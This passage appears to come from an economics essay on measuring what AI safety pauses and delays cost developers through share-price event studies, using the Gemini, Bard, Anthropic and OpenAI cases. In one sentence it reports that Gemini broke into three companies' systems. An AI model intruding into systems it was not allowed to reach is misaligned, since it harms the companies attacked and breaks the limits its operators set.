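Dividing by 1 − p corrects the estimate but magnifies the noise by the same factor, so the corrected figure is almost useless for a widely expected measure. This is a particular risk with new laws. *Identifying the Heterogeneous Impact of Highly Anticipated Events* (2022) estimates that investors gave the American tax law of 2017 a probability of up to 95 per cent a month before it passed. Its simulations show that noise can lead researchers to misclassify most companies as winners or losers when prices already reflect so much of the effect.

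Alphabet's share price the day before the Gemini pause doesn't suggest that investors had already priced in most of its cost. The company's abnormal loss on the day of the pause was $18 billion. If investors had already thought a pause 70 per cent likely, that loss would be 30 per cent of the full cost, which would be $60 billion. The shares should then have lost the other $42 billion, about 2.3 per cent, as the complaints spread the day before. Instead they rose by about 1 per cent while the Nasdaq fell.

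The correction matters more for Anthropic, whose prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month. If investors thought a delay of the announced length was 80 per cent likely, the announcement should have taken only $2.8 billion of the full $14 billion cost off the company's value. The rest would have been in the price since the shares first traded.

Researchers can sometimes estimate p from market prices. In a prediction market, traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 per cent. Langer and Lemoine use share options instead. They look for an option that would be nearly worthless unless the event happened. If the option costs 20 cents the day before the event and $1 the day after, and no other news has affected its price, investors had given the event a probability of about 20 per cent. They estimate a 12 per cent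 probability for the Republican victory in the 2016 American elections, within the 7 to 26 per cent range implied by polls, bookmakers and prediction markets.

This method works less well for bad news. It would need options that pay out when a share falls steeply, but investors also buy these as insurance against crashes of every kind. The options would therefore keep some value even without the event, and the method would overstate p. Langer and Lemoine's second method uses expected volatility, but it works only if investors know the date of the event in advance, which they rarely do for a sudden pause.

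Ignoring p can make important events look trivial. Langer and Lemoine found that markets had foreseen the outcomes of most meetings of the oil cartel OPEC between 2012 and 2016. Share and oil prices therefore barely reacted to most of the meetings, but this was not evidence that OPEC had lost its influence. Once they corrected for p, two meetings with small measured effects were among the more important of the 13 they studied.

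Assuming the same p for every event distorts pooled studies too. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, re-examined the American presidential elections from 1928 to 1996. When they gave every Republican candidate an even chance, a Republican victory appeared to raise share prices by 1.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant. When they used the betting odds of the time instead, the estimate was 3.0 per cent and significant. Pooled studies of AI incidents have a similar weakness if they treat every incident as a complete surprise.

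### Whether abnormal returns track value

Investors can also be wrong, and the best evidence on how well their reactions track value comes from takeovers. In *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020) collected 47,543 takeovers announced by listed American companies between 1980 and 2018. The Journal of Finance published the final version in 2026, with Ruidi Huang as a fourth author.

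They used the market model to calculate the buyer's CAR over three days and over 11, and compared it with what happened later:

- whether the buyer wrote off a large part of the premium it had paid for the target within five years, as buyers did in 15 per cent of the 6,128 deals with suitable data
- the buyer's profit relative to its assets, adjusted for its industry and its own past, over the next three years and again over years four to six
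- whether the buyer completed the deal

The write-offs and the two profit measures come from different data but agree fairly well, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.67, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations of these three measures, and of deal completion, with the CARs lie between −0.01 and 0.02. A simple model using facts known on the day, such as the buyer's size and the form of payment, predicted the outcomes reasonably well. Buyers that the model ranked in the top 30 per cent beat those in the bottom 30 per cent by 8 to 11 per cent over five years, while sorting by CAR gave a gap of less than 3 per cent. Removing deals that investors had probably anticipated did not change the result.

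Ben-David and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the dollar reaction, much as above, into the value of the deal and whatever the announcement reveals about the buyer itself. A takeover may show, for example, that the buyer's own research has failed or that it has a new strategy. In 2020 Microsoft bought the security company CyberX for $160 million, and its abnormal return implied a gain of $33.5 billion, about 200 times the price. For 128 of 140 takeovers by the network equipment maker Cisco, the implied gain or loss was larger than the whole deal. Across the full sample, the dollar reaction varied 6 to 13 times more with the size of the buyer than with the size of the deal.

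That last finding is weaker evidence for X than it appears, because ordinary noise also grows in dollars with the size of the company. Noise could also explain much of the missing correlation. The three-day CARs had a standard deviation of 6.6 per cent. If a typical deal changes the buyer's value by 0.5 per cent, the correlation could not exceed 0.5/6.6, or about 0.08, even if investors judged every deal perfectly and the accounts later recorded its exact value.

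Noise explains the results for groups of deals less well. Ben-David and colleagues sorted the takeovers into 16 types. The type with the highest average CAR, 2.8 per cent, had the worst outcomes, with write-offs in about a quarter of deals. Averaging removes most noise, so investors were either misjudging these deals or reacting to something else about the buyers. Misjudgement is quite possible, since Kwon and Tang (2021), in *Reactions to News and Reasoning By Exemplars*, find that investors overreact to kinds of news with more extreme outcomes, including takeovers and changes of leadership, and underreact to kinds with less extreme outcomes.

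A voluntary safety delay, like a takeover, is a decision managers make for reasons investors can only guess at, so investors learn something about the company as well as the delay from the announcement. The CyberX problem also appears in Alphabet's case, where the fall in value was far larger than any plausible profit from pictures of people. With enough events, researchers could run the same check on AI developers by testing whether dollar losses rise with the revenue of the withdrawn product or only with the size of the company.

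The comparison with takeovers is looser for safety failures. Managers do not choose when a user posts an embarrassing answer, although they often choose when to disclose an intrusion. A failure can also be large relative to the company. Among takeovers, the deal accounted for more of the reaction as its relative size grew, but never for much more than half. A fault in Claude affects most of what Anthropic sells, so a larger part of the reaction may concern the fault itself.

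Ben-David and colleagues also studied takeovers that companies called off. If the buyer's shares had first fallen because the deal was bad, cancelling it should have reversed the fall, but the shares rose in only 53 per cent of cases. The same test would work for safety measures. If investors sold a developer's shares because of a pause, they should buy them back when the pause ends unexpectedly early. Gemini's pause is a poor test case because Google had promised from the start to bring the feature back.

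### Four kinds of day

A single price change cannot be separated into the cost of a measure, the cost of a failure and noise. An alternative is to compare days on which different parts are present. The table shows abnormal returns for Gemini and Anthropic and the unadjusted price change for Bard.

| | Safety measure | No safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | Gemini, 26 February 2024: −4.1% | Bard, 8 February 2023: about −8% |
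| **No failure** | Anthropic, 30 November 2026: +14.4% | Ordinary days: about 0% on average |

Comparing the Bard case with ordinary days could show what a failure costs when the company withdraws nothing. Comparing the Anthropic case with ordinary days could show the effect of a measure that no failure prompted. Comparing Gemini with Bard is most useful for judging a pause, because both cases followed an embarrassing failure of the same company's chatbot. If the failures were equally serious, the cost of failure would cancel out and leave the effect of the pause.

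The estimated effect of pausing Gemini depends on which failure it is compared with. Taken literally, the comparison with Bard's mistake means that the pause raised Alphabet's value by about 4 per cent, or $70 billion. But the two failures were not equally serious to investors, since Bard's mistake came a day after Microsoft had launched a rival chatbot. Google also withdrew nothing when it disclosed in September 2026 that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems, and Alphabet's shares first rose by 0.25 per cent. Compared with that case, the pause appears to have cost Alphabet about 4 per cent.

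Even a perfectly matched pair of failures, one with a pause and one without, would be too little data to measure the effect of a pause reliably. If Alphabet's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.7 per cent, noise alone gives the difference between two single-day returns a 95 per cent margin of error of plus or minus 4.7 percentage points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a pause changes the reaction by 1 percentage point, a researcher would need about 45 failures with a pause and 45 without. Detecting a half-point effect would take about 180 of each. These sample sizes apply only if every failure costs the same. If the true cost varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 3 per cent, even a 1-point effect would take more than 180 of each to detect.

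Another problem is that companies tend to withdraw a product after the worst failures, and studying more cases would not remove this bias. Suppose serious failures cost 6 per cent of a company's value, minor ones cost 1 per cent, and a withdrawal always saves 1 per cent. If 80 per cent of withdrawals follow serious failures, companies that withdraw a product lose 4 per cent on average. If only 20 per cent of the failures without a withdrawal are serious, companies that keep selling the product lose 2 per cent on average. Withdrawals would therefore appear to cost 2 per cent when they actually save 1 per cent.

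A fair comparison would match failures by seriousness, judged before anyone looks at the share price. Withdrawals made for reasons unrelated to seriousness would allow an even better comparison, for example when a regulator's deadline forced some developers to act and not others.

### Better designs

Minute-by-minute prices reduce noise and the influence of unrelated news. Snowberg and colleagues illustrate this with the 2004 US presidential election. Between 3 and 5 p.m. on election day, misleading exit polls lowered George W. Bush's chance of re-election by about 30 percentage points, and the S&P 500 fell by 0.7 per cent. This implies that the index would be 2.3 per cent higher under Bush than under John Kerry. As the results came in that night, Bush's chance rose by 65 percentage points and the index by 1.3 per cent, which implies a difference of 2.0 per cent. By contrast, a researcher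 who picked one of nine reasonable event windows and one of three starting probabilities could get an estimate anywhere from −7.5 to +12.8 per cent.

Random price movements grow roughly with the square root of time. If Alphabet's daily standard deviation is 1.7 per cent, it is about 0.5 per cent over half an hour of a 390-minute trading day, and the smallest statistically significant loss drops from $60 billion to about $17 billion. For Anthropic, with a daily standard deviation of 7.7 per cent, the half-hour threshold is still about $50 billion, far more than the $14 billion a six-week delay should cost. A short window also works only if investors react at once. Alphabet's large fall came two trading days after the pause, and few people can judge a 4,000-word essay in half an hour.

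Events on different days are easier to separate. For example, a developer might lose $10 billion in market value when a failure becomes public on Monday and gain $1 billion when it announces a pause on Thursday. If investors had thought a pause 50 per cent likely, its full effect is a gain of $2 billion. Monday's price already included half of that gain, so the failure alone would have cost $11 billion. This calculation works only if nothing new about the failure comes out by Thursday. With Gemini, complaints about its text answers continued to spread after the pause.

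A company's own revenue forecasts give an estimate of M that does not depend on its share price. Roblox's cut to its forecast after its age checks is the best example so far, though Roblox did not say how much of the cut was due to the checks. Most developers disclose less. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei's essay on the "costly delays" caused by holding back launches, but gives no figure. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day its chief executive described its caution as costly, which is another reason not to treat the price change as a measure of M.

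Analysts' forecasts can help separate the cost of the pause from the cost of the failure, especially if they are broken down by product. If analysts cut their forecasts for Gemini subscriptions after the pause but left those for search alone, the pause itself would be the likelier cause of the lost revenue. Cuts to the search forecasts would point instead to investors' loss of trust in Google. If the shares fall by 4 per cent and profit forecasts by only 0.2 per cent, the rest of the fall must reflect lower expected profits beyond the forecast period, a higher discount rate or noise. But analysts sometimes lower their forecasts because the share price has fallen, so their published reasons matter as well as the numbers.

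The benchmark index can also distort the result if it includes rivals that gain from a developer's bad news. Brattle gives the example of Intel, whose shares fell sharply in July 2020 when it announced a delay to its next generation of chips, while those of its rival AMD rose. An index containing AMD would exaggerate Intel's loss. If rivals make up 30 per cent of an index and gain 3 per cent from a developer's bad news, the index rises by 0.9 per cent. For a share with b = 1.2, that adds 1.1 percentage points to the apparent loss, or $19 billion at Alphabet's market value in February 2024.

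Brattle suggests leaving affected rivals out of the index, using only the broad market, or modelling what the index would have done without the news. Deciding which companies to leave out is hard in AI, because the affected companies may not be rivals in the usual sense. After Anthropic released a tool for routine legal work in February 2026, the shares of the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. The share prices of such companies could provide a useful check. If investors believe that a delay will hold Claude back, shares in the companies that Claude threatens should rise.

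### Costs that no share price contains

A perfect estimate of M would still be the cost to one company's shareholders. For society as a whole, the sum is different:

net cost to society = developer's loss − rivals' gains + customers' losses − harm to outsiders avoided

Suppose a pause costs a developer $10 billion. Rivals gain $7 billion of that because customers switch to them, the customers lose $1 billion in convenience, and people who never used the product avoid $6 billion of harm. The net cost to society is 10 − 7 + 1 − 6 = −$2 billion, so society gains $2 billion from the pause, even though an accurate event study of the developer's stock would measure a $10 billion loss.

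Harm to outsiders is the hardest of these to find in share prices. Nicolas and colleagues studied bursts of criticism on Twitter. The 253 about the environment had no detectable effect on share prices, while those about a company's governance or its treatment of people did. This suggests that disapproval on behalf of outsiders costs shareholders little by itself. The study excludes actual controversies, so it does not show whether investors react to pollution that leads to fines.

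Business that moves to a rival is a loss to the developer, but for society as a whole it is mostly a transfer. If customers leave a developer that has paused for one that takes fewer precautions, the first developer's shareholders lose money and the public gets less safety than the pause was meant to provide. Adding up the gains of listed rivals would show some of this shift, but not the business that goes to OpenAI, which is unlisted.

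The effect of OpenAI's safety measures can't be measured directly either, because OpenAI has no share price. If scrapping its model release in September 2026 had reduced the company's $1.25 trillion value by 2 per cent, the loss would have been $25 billion. SoftBank's stake would have lost a little over $3 billion, which would be hard to detect because SoftBank's share price is so volatile. Until Anthropic listed in November, event studies of safety measures could cover only diversified developers such as Alphabet, for which a delayed model matters least.
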